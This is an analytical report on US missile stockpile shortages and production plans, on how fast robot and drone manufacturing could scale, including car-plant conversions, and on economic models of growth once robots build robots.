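By late July, CSIS estimated that the US stock of Patriot interceptors had fallen by about 65 percent, according to ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026).

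The Pentagon denies that there is a shortage. According to the Washington Examiner's *Rebuilding US munitions stockpiles used in Iran war could take years*, its head, Pete Hegseth, called the idea a "manufactured story" in June, but he has also said that refilling the stocks could take "months and years", depending on the weapon. GAO's *DOD Munitions* reports that a Pentagon official told Congress in 2025, before the war, that several key munitions were in short supply.

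The denial is more plausible if it refers only to Iran. CSIS judges that enough missiles remain for any plausible scenario there and that the danger lies in a war with China. Its judgment about Iran may be too confident. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026), President Trump reportedly called off a major attack on Iran in July because of a shortage of interceptors.

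The shortage of long-range missiles for a war with China is hard to dispute. The Pentagon moved so many extended-range JASSMs to the Middle East that only about 425 remained elsewhere. In a 2024 war game about China, American forces fired 500 in the first three weeks. The United States still has plenty of JDAMs, guided bombs as precise and powerful as a Tomahawk, but an aircraft has to fly over enemy territory to drop them. A CSIS analysis in November warned that American forces might have to fall back on weapons with ranges under 300 miles (Fletcher, 2026, *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows*).

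### The plan to build more

In 2026 the Pentagon signed framework agreements with Lockheed Martin and RTX, the two main manufacturers, to expand production over periods of up to seven years. Japan already builds some Patriot interceptors under licence, and other allies may follow.

| Weapon | Capacity a year before the agreements | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 MSE (newest Patriot interceptor) | about 600 | 2,000 by 2030 |
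| THAAD | 96 | 400 |
| Tomahawk | 250 at the normal rate | over 1,000 |
| SM-6 (ship-launched interceptor) | 125 at the normal rate | over 500 |
| Extended-range JASSM | 325 at the normal rate | no agreement |

The Pentagon has often ordered far fewer missiles than manufacturers can build. In the 2026 budget year it ordered 341 PAC-3 interceptors and about 64 Tomahawks. It has received no THAAD interceptors since 2023, and earlier schedules showed none arriving until 2027. Some of the output also goes to foreign customers. Saudi Arabia is waiting for 730 PAC-3 interceptors, more than a year of normal production. The Pentagon has delayed 400 Tomahawks for Japan by up to two years while it refills its own stocks.

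CSIS concludes that the immediate problem is "not money, but time", because missiles arriving now come from budgets passed before 2024. But today's delay is partly due to small orders in the past, so steady spending in peacetime would have shortened it.

The new agreements themselves provide no money. Since June the Pentagon has signed contracts worth up to $58.6 billion for PAC-3 MSE, up to $35 billion for THAAD and $22.9 billion for Tomahawk. But 92 percent of the 3,203 PAC-3 MSE interceptors it requested for the 2027 budget year depend on a separate spending bill whose path through Congress was still unclear in August. *Munitions Procurement and the Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget*, a report from CNAS, another Washington think tank, calls the 2027 budget necessary but insufficient to close the gap.

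Estimates also differ on when output will peak. Burger reads a seven-year agreement as reaching its target around 2033, while CSIS expects PAC-3 MSE production to reach 2,000 a year by 2030. The July contract supports the earlier date, provided that supplies of solid rocket motors and other parts keep pace. Burger also gives longer delivery times, 42 to 64 months for the main interceptors, because she counts from contract signing until the last missile in the batch is finished.

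Cheaper cruise missiles should arrive sooner than Tomahawks, which take 34 months from contract to first delivery. In May the Pentagon agreed to buy about 10,000 ground-launched missiles from four companies by the start of 2030, and one of them, Anduril, is due to deliver the first 1,000 in 2027. The Air Force wants over 27,000 cheap air-launched missiles in the next five years, including 1,000 in 2027 and more than 5,000 in 2028.

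These dates are only plans. Some of the companies are new to production on this scale, and the first winners of the Pentagon's small-drone programme were late with far simpler weapons. Cheap missiles may also be poor substitutes for Tomahawks against the best-defended targets. But if they can hit even half of the targets that would otherwise need a Tomahawk, they will make the Tomahawk stock last longer, much as Merops drones do for Patriots.

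### Past attempts to increase output in a crisis

The United States has tried to speed up munitions production in most of its wars since Korea, usually with disappointing results. After a 1982 exercise, the Pentagon concluded that six months of emergency effort "would yield only a negligible increase in production", because parts were slow to arrive, equipment was scarce and some items had only one supplier.

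Loidolt compares four types of missile that the United States gave to Ukraine and then tried to replace. Congress quickly funded replacements for all four. The Army ordered replacement Stingers within 20 days of getting the funds.

| Missile | American buying before the 2022 invasion | Growth in output, 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 MSE | over 1,000 in 2015–21 | over 100% |
| GMLRS artillery rocket | over 26,000 in 2017–21, including foreign orders | 40% |
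| Javelin anti-tank missile | few, with production barely active | 14% |
| Stinger anti-aircraft missile | none for 18 years | first deliveries due in mid-2026 |

Production of the most advanced missile grew the most, so complexity did not hold the others back. Loidolt attributes the growth to regular buying before the crisis, which had kept the production lines and their suppliers working. The makers of GMLRS had already bought a lifetime supply of a chip that was going out of production. Stinger's makers had to redesign parts of its seeker because the originals were no longer sold, and most of the workers who knew how to assemble it by hand had retired.

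Four cases are too few to settle the question, and the missiles also differed in how much funding they received during the crisis. The Pentagon reported $755 million in Ukraine-related spending for PAC-3 MSE but only $78 million to expand Javelin production, although the two figures may not cover the same things. But the makers of PAC-3 MSE began enlarging their factory in 2019 and had planned to raise output before Russia invaded, which fits Loidolt's account better.

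If Loidolt is right, stockpiles and wartime production both depend on regular purchases. A government that buys missiles for its stockpile every year also keeps open the factories it will need in a war. If it stops buying when the stockpile is full, it eventually loses both the stockpile and the factories.

The Pentagon has no overall plan for balancing stored missiles against those built during a war. In November 2026 GAO reported that no plan links munitions production and funding to what the military needs, and that no office is in charge of fixing the shortages. The increase in 155 mm shell production, for example, was a response to events rather than to the military's total requirement. GAO warned that the Pentagon could build too many of some munitions while others stay short. It also found that the Pentagon does not regularly check its inventory data against the services' own records.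 Lawrence (2026) reports in *The military lacks an ‘overarching plan’ to improve munition stockpiles* that Pentagon officials largely agreed with GAO's recommendations.

### Would a war over Taiwan be short or long?

In the short-war view, the fight for Taiwan would be decided in its first weeks, while a Chinese invasion fleet crossed the strait and landed troops. Missiles that arrived two years later would be too late to sink those ships, and retaking an occupied island would be much harder than defending it. Several public war games support the emphasis on stockpiles, suggesting that American forces could run out of key munitions within weeks.

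Ruhe and Cicurel assume that six weeks of war with China would use twice as many missiles as the war with Iran did. This is a rough guess, not the result of a model. If it is right, the pre-war Patriot stock would have lasted about 39 days, and the roughly 1,100 interceptors left after the ceasefire would last about 18 days.

Those who expect a long war point out that a great power does not surrender just because it runs out of missiles. Germany planned for short campaigns in the Second World War, but the war lasted years and its enemies outproduced it. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is now in its fifth year. Mark Cancian of CSIS told The Commercial Dispatch that the war in Ukraine had shown that wars can drag on and require large stocks of advanced weapons. He said that American planners had assumed after the Cold War that future wars would be short and regional, so manufacturers shrank. Seapower's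 *Bare Shelves* adds that enemies could try to win a war of attrition by making cheap weapons that force the United States to use up expensive ones.

The war games are weaker evidence for a short war than they may seem, because the 2024 game covered only about three weeks. It could show how quickly missiles run out but not when the war would end. The long-war view also has a gap, because a country with more industry can still lose what it was fighting for before its new factories open. Each side would also try to choose the length of war that suits it. If American missile stocks are low until about 2030 and high afterwards, China has a reason to act before then.

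A country that cannot know how long a war will last needs enough stored missiles to survive until its extra production arrives, and then enough production to keep fighting. The United States is short of both, but only the shortage of stored missiles could make it lose a war in the first months.

### How automation would shift the answer

Automation would make production matter earlier in a war if it shortened lead times. The table applies the formula (C − P) × L to Patriots, assuming that they are used at the rate of the Iran war and that output stays normal until the increase begins.

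| Lead time | Interceptors needed to last until extra output arrives |
|---|---|
| 51 months | 45,000 |
| 25 months | 22,000 |
| 12 months | 10,600 |
| 6 months | 5,300 |
| 3 months | 2,600 |

The pre-war stock of 2,300 missiles would be enough only if the lead time fell below 79 days. Output would then have to rise to about 11,200 a year, 17 times the normal rate, to stop the stock from running out.

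Robots could remove some of the delay. According to Ruhe and Cicurel, the final assembly of a PAC-3 interceptor still depends on welders, electricians and machinists doing precise work by hand, and such workers take years to train. If robots had assembled Stingers, the skill would not have been lost to retirement during the 18 years without orders. But automating final assembly would move the bottleneck to suppliers. Pentagon researchers in the 2010s found that 98 percent of the critical lower-tier components in 35 key munitions had only one supplier each. All those suppliers would have to speed up too, and replacing one that couldn't may require years of testing.

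An enemy could also automate its production. American doctrine is to fire two interceptors at each incoming missile or drone, so an enemy that built and launched 10,000 missiles a year would force the defender to use 20,000 interceptors. If both sides could expand production within weeks, stockpiles would still decide the opening of a war, but what followed would depend much more on relative output and cost.

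Rapid obsolescence is another reason to rely on production. If a tenth of the remaining useful drones in a stockpile became obsolete each month, only 28 percent of the original stockpile would still be useful after a year. A government that expects a war but doesn't know when it will start would do better to buy a modest number of drones and keep factories ready to build the latest design.

The argument is much weaker for missiles and interceptors. Stingers bought before 2004 were still useful in Ukraine in 2022, after the Army had extended their service life. A missile's electronics usually age fastest, so a government could store motors and casings and add new electronics later. Ruhe and Cicurel recommend stockpiling the parts with the longest lead times and designing missiles so that a new seeker can be fitted without recertifying the whole weapon.

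Idle factory capacity also decays. Machines need maintenance, suppliers close, and a production line that has never made the current design may fail when needed, as the Mesquite shell plant did. Keeping a factory ready therefore means running it regularly, even at a low rate.

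## How fast could today's industry scale up robots and drones?

The value of keeping factories ready for war depends on how quickly they can expand. In an April 2026 study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière estimate how fast the world could raise robot production if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that demand is almost unlimited and money is no obstacle, but that ordinary engineers, managers and workers still run the factories. They leave out the effect of robots building more robots, which would speed up production only after industry had made a great many.

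| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |

Humanoids show the fastest growth, but from a base of a few hundred robots. Most buyers want them for research or marketing because the robots can do little useful work. The trend for quadrupeds is more reliable. Companies already use them for inspection and security, and Chinese makers sell basic models for about $1,600.

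### What past emergencies suggest

Denain and Rivière looked at six cases in which a war suddenly raised demand. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year before and after the shock, so 1.25 means growth of 25 percent a year. The last column divides the factor after the shock by the factor before it.

| Case | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
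| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| US and EU shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

The study uses a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2, based on the most comparable cases. That range fits the planes, tanks and shells but leaves out rubber, which started from almost nothing, and drones. A quadruped industry that doubles every ten months grows 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives annual growth of 3.2- to 5.1-fold, or a doubling about every five to seven months. The study's own range is five to eight months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots.

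The drone figure is low because it covers the whole world. Ukraine's FPV output grew more than eightfold a year between 2022 and 2025, while world output of all drones doubled over the same period, from roughly 7.5 million to 16 million. That increase is about as large as what Ukraine and Russia now build together. Their output grew very fast, but the large civilian industry grew slowly. Ukraine could also import parts, which the world as a whole cannot do, so no global surge could match Ukraine's pace for long.

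### Factories and parts

Robot output can't rise far above its current trend until new factories open. Denain and Rivière estimate six to nine months for a new plant in China. They base this partly on Tesla's Shanghai car plant, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, though 10 to 12 months is more usual in China. Converting an old plant saves much more time in the West than in China, because a new plant in the West takes at least two years.

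One estimate of the factory space robots need is based on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant where the American company Agility makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year and hopes to make 10,000. If the plant reaches 60 percent of that target, each square foot would yield 0.09 humanoids a year, about the same as the 0.1 cars per square foot of a typical car plant. Ten million humanoids a year would then need 110 million square feet, or about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, and some 40,000 workers to build them.

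Staffing looks manageable. *Tesla shares first look at Optimus pilot production line in Fremont Factory* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that Tesla plans 12,000 jobs for a line making a million Optimus humanoids a year. Ten such lines would employ 120,000 people, the top of the range Denain and Rivière give for ten million robots.

Parts are a tighter limit. For each part, the next table shows how many robots of a given type the world could build each year if that type used all of the part's current output.

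| Part | Humanoids | Quadrupeds |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | – |
| Strain-wave reducers | 1 million | 1.5 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure joint angles | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
| Planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a straight push | 1.5 million | – |
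| Lead screws and ball screws (each) | 2.5 million | – |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 7.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 10 million |

Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are so plentiful that even a hundredfold rise in robot output would not exhaust them. Reducers are scarce because each robot needs so many. The humanoid in the study has six planetary reducers in load-bearing joints such as the thighs and four cycloidal ones in joints such as the elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so

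3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 and 2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000.

Doubling the output of only one type would not allow any more humanoids to be built. The third type, the compact strain-wave reducer, is less scarce at 12 million a year, which is enough for a million robots that use 12 each.

That design has simple hands. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* counts 28 actuators (motor units that move joints) in the body of Tesla's Optimus and another 50 in its hands. If each of those 50 needed a small strain-wave reducer on top of the study's 12, current output would supply only about 190,000 robots. Denain and Rivière doubt this will slow early growth much, since warehouse work and light manufacturing don't need full dexterity, and good software has often made up for simple grippers.

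Reducer output can also grow. Reducers must be accurate to within micrometres, but making them doesn't require clean rooms, as computer chips do, and Chinese manufacturers are already investing heavily. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a demand shock, and think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible if there is one. McKinsey is more worried about strain-wave reducers and roller screws, because few companies make them and new production lines need special tooling and long testing. The rankings differ partly because Denain and Rivière start from how many of each part the world makes now, while McKinsey looks at how hard it would be to make more.

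### Output by the end of 2030

Suppose the demand shock comes at the end of 2027. By then, on current trends, the world would be making about 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 quadrupeds a year. The humanoid figure assumes that growth slows to a doubling every nine months. Denain and Rivière estimate yearly output three years after the shock as follows:

| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very hard |
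|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | over 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The wartime growth rates alone would give 10 to 30 million humanoids. The estimates in the table are lower because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, which leaves only about two years of rapid growth. All these estimates have wide margins of error. A robot that could replace most manual workers might attract far more money than any wartime programme, but companies would lack a wartime government's power to redirect whole industries.

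In a war, which products scale up first could matter as much as the totals. Drone makers don't need purpose-built factories, so they can expand in the first year, while humanoid makers would still be waiting for their factories to be built. But the study counts drones without warheads, so a shortage of explosives could limit production of armed drones well before it reached these totals.

### A billion robots from car plants?

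In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives a far larger estimate. He suggests that converted car plants could make about a billion humanoids a year within five years.

He first argues that robots would become cheap. A humanoid cost about $100,000 when he wrote, and companies made perhaps 10,000 a year. The cost of solar power fell by about 20 percent each time production doubled. If robots follow the same pattern, ten doublings, or a roughly thousandfold increase in production, would bring the cost down to

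$100,000 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ $10,700.

At $10,000, a robot working day and night for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour, before maintenance, electricity and computing. Demand at that price could reach a billion robots a year. Todd thinks the cost could eventually fall another tenfold, to $1,000, because a humanoid contains about a tenth of the material in a car. He doubles this estimate to $2,000 in case the parts for fine movement stay expensive.

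The result depends heavily on the assumed 20 percent fall in cost per doubling. Todd cites estimates for other industries that range from 5 to 40 percent. Over ten doublings, a 5 percent rate would give a cost of about $60,000, and a 40 percent rate about $600. The Epoch study by Denain and Rivière also assumes nearly unlimited demand, so cost does not explain why its conclusions differ from Todd's.

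The gap comes from how Todd estimates robot production from car production. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which weigh 135 billion kg in total at 1,500 kg each. Dividing by 80 kg, the weight of a humanoid, gives 1.7 billion robots. He halves this because conversion would be imperfect, and rounds the result to a billion. Replacing his assumptions with those of the Epoch study shows which ones account for the gap.

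| What limits output | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Weight of all cars made, at 50% efficiency | 840 million |
| Floor space of all car plants, at 0.09 humanoids per square foot | 81 million |
| Reducers, after a 10- to 30-fold expansion | 5–15 million |
| Reducers, at current output | 500,000 |

Measuring factories by floor space instead of weight cuts the total about tenfold. A humanoid is far lighter than a car, but it has many small joints that workers must assemble and test, so building one may take about as much space as building a car. This step is uncertain because the 0.09 figure rests on a target that RoboFab is far from meeting, and because a mature plant might need much less space per robot.

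Reducers account for most of the remaining gap. Building a billion humanoids a year would take 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current annual output, and car plants don't make them. Todd acknowledges that another part could be the bottleneck, and asks readers who know manufacturing for help. He notes that if car plants couldn't be converted at all, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years, with output doubling every year.

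Some of the difference also arises because Todd allows up to five years, while the Epoch estimates stop three years after the shock. Two more years at the wartime growth rates would turn 5 to 10 million humanoids into roughly 60 to 300 million, if the supply of parts kept pace. A billion robots a year is therefore a reasonable guess at what the car industry's metal and labour could eventually support, but a poor forecast for the first few years of an emergency.

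### What a converted plant can reuse

A car plant that switches to making robots keeps its building, power supply, transport links and trained workers. Many of its largest machines are less useful, because an 80 kg robot requires little of the work that presses and welding lines do on car bodies.

Existing parts suppliers may be more useful for scaling up robot production than existing assembly plants. According to McKinsey, companies already make motors, power electronics, bearings, cameras and battery cells in large numbers for electric cars and consumer electronics, and these need only minor changes for humanoids. Balance sensors and some encoders need more work. Strain-wave reducers, roller screws and force sensors have no comparable mass market. This gap is serious because actuators, which use these parts, make up 40 to 60 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts, while batteries make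 up only 5 to 10 percent. The motors also need rare-earth magnets, and Elon Musk has said that a shortage of these affected Optimus production.

Car suppliers are starting to make parts for humanoid robots. McKinsey describes one that had no humanoid business and became a major supplier of actuators in under two years. But most suppliers won't build dedicated production lines until orders are large and predictable, and orders will stay small until the robots get cheaper. A government could break this deadlock by guaranteeing purchases.

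Phone assemblers have circuit-board lines that could make flight controllers and motor controllers, and workers used to fitting tiny parts, but they have no particular advantage in making gears. Small drones suit such firms better than humanoids do, because drone motors drive the propellers directly and need no reduction gears. Still, Jabil, a contract electronics manufacturer, has become the production partner for Apptronik's Apollo humanoid.

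### Two conversions in practice

Denain and Rivière say refitting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months, and cite Ford's assembly plant in Louisville, Kentucky. They say it switched from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months, but the plant had been shut for only four months when their study came out. The 8 to 10 months was the planned length of the closure, which Ford Authority (2025) reported, citing the autoworkers' union.

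The last petrol cars left the line at Ford's Louisville plant on 17 December 2025, according to MarkLines' *Ford Escape, Lincoln Corsair production ends at Louisville Assembly*. Kothari's *Ford Converts Louisville Plant For The $28,000 Fathom Electric Truck* reports that crews then removed 25,000 tons of old equipment in more than 2,600 truckloads and poured concrete over 230,000 square feet of floor. Ford also retrained workers to build the electric truck as three large sections that are joined near the end of assembly. In August 2026 the company announced that it had finished the $2 billion conversion in under a year, but then said the work was still under way. It expected the first prototypes in early 2027, more than 12 months after the last petrol car.

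Ford was in no great hurry and chose to adopt a new way of building cars at the same time, so a wartime government could probably get a plant running sooner. But Ford was only replacing one kind of vehicle with another. It kept the building and many of the workers, but little of the old machinery. Local television station WDRB reported that the union expected 2,300 production workers to be laid off during the refit, while electricians and other skilled trades stayed on. A country converting many plants at once would need far more of those skilled workers, and might run short of them before buildings.

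Tesla's plant in Fremont, California, is a closer test because Tesla is converting a car line there to build humanoid robots. The last Model S and Model X came off the line on 9 May 2026, according to EVXL's *Tesla Builds Last Model S And Model X At Fremont* (2026), and Noqta reports that Tesla dismantled the line in 46 days. By October Tesla had started building Optimus there, but in its quarterly update it described this as an "Early Ramp" and gave no output target, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026).

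Building the robots has been slower than clearing the space for them. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that by September Tesla was making several hundred robots a week, but their hands were breaking and suppliers couldn't keep up. Three hundred a week would be nearly 16,000 a year, as many humanoids as the whole world made in 2025, but less than 2 percent of Tesla's target of a million. In a post quoted by EVANNEX, Musk wrote, "This is not like making a car." The robot has about 10,000 unique parts and no established supply chain.

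Musk now expects large-scale production around the last quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). That would be about a year and a half after the last car. His forecasts have been too optimistic before. Digital Today reports that in January 2025 he predicted about 10,000 robots that year, and a year later admitted that none was doing useful work in Tesla's factories.

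### Carmakers and weapons

France has gone furthest in bringing carmakers into drone production. The government approached Renault in 2024, and the company agreed to take part if projects were under the defence ministry's authority and created work for its French sites. Its first project is Chorus, a long-range drone it is developing with the aerospace firm Turgis Gaillard. Brussels Signal (2026) reported that a new line at Renault's Le Mans plant would use up to 200 of the plant's 1,800 workers and make up to 600 drones a month, with engines from another Renault factory. Renault builds only the structure. Any warhead is installed after delivery, according to Tarantas News' *Renault partners with Turgis & Gaillard for drone production in France*.

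Renault's second project shows that a carmaker can contribute design skills as well as factory space. Thales makes about 100 Toutatis attack drones a year, according to Euronext, partly by 3D printing. Renault Group says in *Military drones and multi-role vehicles* that its engineers redesigned the Toutatis with 20 percent fewer components and 40 percent fewer fasteners. The new version will use moulded plastic, which is much faster to produce in bulk. Renault plans to start production as early as 2027 and make 1,000 a month in the first year, 120 times Thales's current rate.

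Loeve and Guillaume calculate in *France's drone production shifts from policy ambition to factory floor* that this, together with plans by the car suppliers Schaeffler and Forvia, could bring French output to 60,000 drones a year. Ukraine would make that many in just over two days if it builds 10 million this year, as its president says it will. French industry could probably make more, but officials want enough drones for training, and factories that can expand in a crisis, rather than large stocks that soon become obsolete. The head of France's drone industry association says there are still too few orders.

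The United States is at an earlier stage. In June 2026 GM's defence subsidiary signed a memorandum with Lockheed Martin. A Lockheed executive said that missile and car supply chains overlap a lot in electronic components and metals, according to Axios' *GM, Lockheed Martin to collaborate on weapons production* (2026). GM has since sent housing components for Patriot missiles to Lockheed.

In November the Pentagon was also talking to GM, Ford and the parts maker Magna about supplying motors, actuators and sensors to drone companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon eyes automotive giants to expand US military drone production*. These parts were among those that held up the Pentagon's first large drone order, so a carmaker might help more by making motors than by assembling whole drones. No company has signed a deal yet. *Uncle Sam Wants GM And Ford To Build Drones* (Chilton, 2026)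 reports that the carmakers worry about their reputations, low profit margins and having no guarantee that orders will last.

Carmakers can help with only some of the shortages in interceptor production. Army Recognition lists precision structural parts, casings and flight-control assemblies among the parts a PAC-3 interceptor needs, but expects seekers, rocket motors and energetics to remain specialised defence work. A converted car plant could therefore make more missile bodies, but they would sit unfinished until motor and seeker production caught up.

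## How fast could production grow once robots build robots?

Today, a country that doubles its factories also needs many more workers to run them. If robots did the work, the country could invest its output in more machines, power plants and robots without waiting for more workers, and each round of investment would make the next one larger. Denain and Rivière leave this feedback out of their estimates, but Binder's yearly doubling of output depends on it. Ten years of such doubling would multiply output by about a thousand.

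### Growth in an economy with one product

Suppose an economy makes only machines, and uses machines to make them. Let s be the share of its output that adds to its stock of machines, and v the value of the machines it needs for each unit of yearly output. Output then grows each year at the rate

g = s / v

and doubles every 0.69 / g years.

According to Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's research note on the industrial explosion for Forethought, American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. That makes v, the ratio of capital to annual output, about 2.1. If all of that output became new capital, the capital stock would grow by 48 percent a year and double in 1.4 years. It would double in 2.9 years if half of the output became new capital, and in 7.2 years if a fifth did.

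Real economies grow far more slowly. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, according to Binder, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Saving more would raise growth only a little at present, because no workers would be free to staff the extra factories.

Factories also need steel, power and parts, so the plants that supply these have to grow too. Suppose one machine can make either one new machine or one unit of steel a year, and each new machine contains half a unit of steel. Then for every two machines that make machines, a third has to make steel. This lowers growth from 100 percent a year to 67 percent and raises the doubling time from 0.7 years to 1.0.

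### Binder's input-output analysis

An input-output table extends this reasoning to a whole economy. It records how much each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity an aluminium smelter uses and the aluminium an aircraft maker uses. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and American military planners later used it to study how fast industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union. The latest detailed American tables cover 402 industries in 2017. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment each industry holds.

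Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the technical series behind his August article, combines these tables with a method from the mathematician John von Neumann. It looks for a mix of industries that can all grow at the same rate g while supplying each other with everything they need. In symbols,

x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

x lists the output of every industry. Ax is what the industries use up in production, Dx is what replaces worn-out capital, and gKx is the new capital they need to grow at rate g. This version assumes that people consume nothing. Only one mix of industries balances the equation with every output above zero, and the g for that mix is the fastest growth the economy can sustain.

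In that mix, machinery makes up 17.1 percent of output, compared with 1.1 percent in the present American economy. Primary metals rise from 0.6 to 6.7 percent, and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 percent. The table below gives the doubling times in years. Each row adds a complication to the ones above it.

| What the model includes | Plants keep today's hours | Plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
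| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Doubled mining and fossil fuel costs | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| About half of output consumed | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The construction row includes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The cost of robots has little effect on how fast output doubles. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot working day and night replaces about four people, and he calculates that it would pay for itself in six weeks. The economy takes far longer to double because robots are only a small part of the capital that has to grow. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, output would double in about two years at today's operating hours.

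Results are similar for other rich countries. The doubling time averages 1.3 years across 16 of them and is longest in Germany, at 1.8 years. Binder told readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that he had found no reliable data for China but expected it to grow somewhat faster because its industry uses more labour and less capital.

The estimates assume production methods designed for human workers. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder removes offices and other things that only people need, and allows each industry to use methods from as far back as 1947. Old methods often used more workers and less machinery, which would help if robot labour were almost free. These changes shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months. He calls this part a "grab bag" of uncertain effects, so the one-year figure is better supported.

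### The first doubling takes longer

No country's economy consists mostly of machine shops, steel mills and building firms. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore starts from the American economy as it is and looks for the fastest route to that ideal mix while keeping consumption at its present level. Binder uses energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size, because every industry needs energy and energy production is slow to expand.

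| Energy output compared with today | Years, today's hours | Years, around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

These figures leave out construction delays. Realistic delays would lengthen the first doubling in the last column from 2.4 years to about four. With plants running around the clock, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

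A government can't make total output double much sooner by spending more. In a simpler version of the model, investing 13 percent of GDP in the automated sector doubles total output in about five years, while investing 0.1 percent doubles it in about twelve. The automated sector grows mostly by reinvesting its own output, so outside money mainly determines its starting size.

Repurposing existing buildings and equipment saves at most a few months, because people need most of them and much of the rest is housing. Converting existing industry increased weapons production far more in the Second World War, when American arms output at first doubled about every 4.6 months. That is much faster than Binder's automated economy would grow, but it lasted only until the country had converted the industry it could spare. An economy of robots could keep doubling for much longer.

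### What a head start would be worth

Binder's claim that a small automated country could outgun a much larger one assumes that it has the raw materials, and he thinks many countries have enough. He adds that a two-year head start would mean four times the production. This follows from the formula

advantage = 2^(lead / doubling time),

which gives 2² = 4 if two countries start at the same size and each doubles once a year.

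The advantage is smaller if growth is slower. With half of output going to consumption, Binder expects the economy to double every 20 months, so a two-year lead would multiply a country's size relative to its rival by 2.3. The gain would be even smaller in the early years. In his scenario with today's operating hours, a country that started two years ahead would have quadrupled its energy output after six years, while its rival's would have doubled. The leader would then have about twice its rival's output if they began the same size, but would only have drawn level if it began at half its rival's size.

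Reinvestment matters as much as timing. Binder compares two equal countries whose output could grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. One reinvests everything, and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. He expects this kind of competition to push countries towards high investment.

But a country can't reinvest what it spends on weapons. If an economy that could double every year put a fifth of its output into arms, its doubling time would rise to 1.25 years. The turnpike theorem, a result in growth economics that Binder uses, implies that a planner with a long horizon should first build up the fastest-growing mix of industries and switch late to whatever product it ultimately wants. A state that followed this plan would spend years building machine tools and power plants while its arsenal stayed small, which would give a rival a reason to attack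 early.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar's note for Forethought covers a longer period than Binder's model, including the years before robots can do all physical work.

| Stage | Estimated speed | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | output rises about tenfold, once | gaps between average and best workers and firms |
| Autonomous robot factories | doubling in about a year at first | value of output compared with capital |
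| Nanotechnology | doubling in days or weeks | how fast small animals multiply |

In the first stage, AI systems watch manual workers through cameras and microphones and tell them what to do. The tenfold estimate is the rounded product of three factors: workers become twice as productive, better management triples output, and office workers who move into manual jobs double the workforce. Forethought's summary of the note suggests that this could happen within a few years.

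This is probably the weakest of the estimates. Workers who produced ten times as much would need far more materials and equipment, which AI advice doesn't supply. The factor of three for management comes from comparing top firms with the average. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder cites data showing that a factory at the 90th percentile makes only about 50 percent more than an average one from the same inputs, and he attributes just a third of the gap between good and bad factories to things AI could fix.

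One of Davidson and Hadshar's two estimates of the speed of the second stage compares a year's manufacturing output with the capital that produced it. At that rate, manufacturing would take about two years to produce as much as its own capital is worth. Building factories fast would lengthen this time, but running them day and night could shorten it, and better management by AI might cut it by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a year or less.

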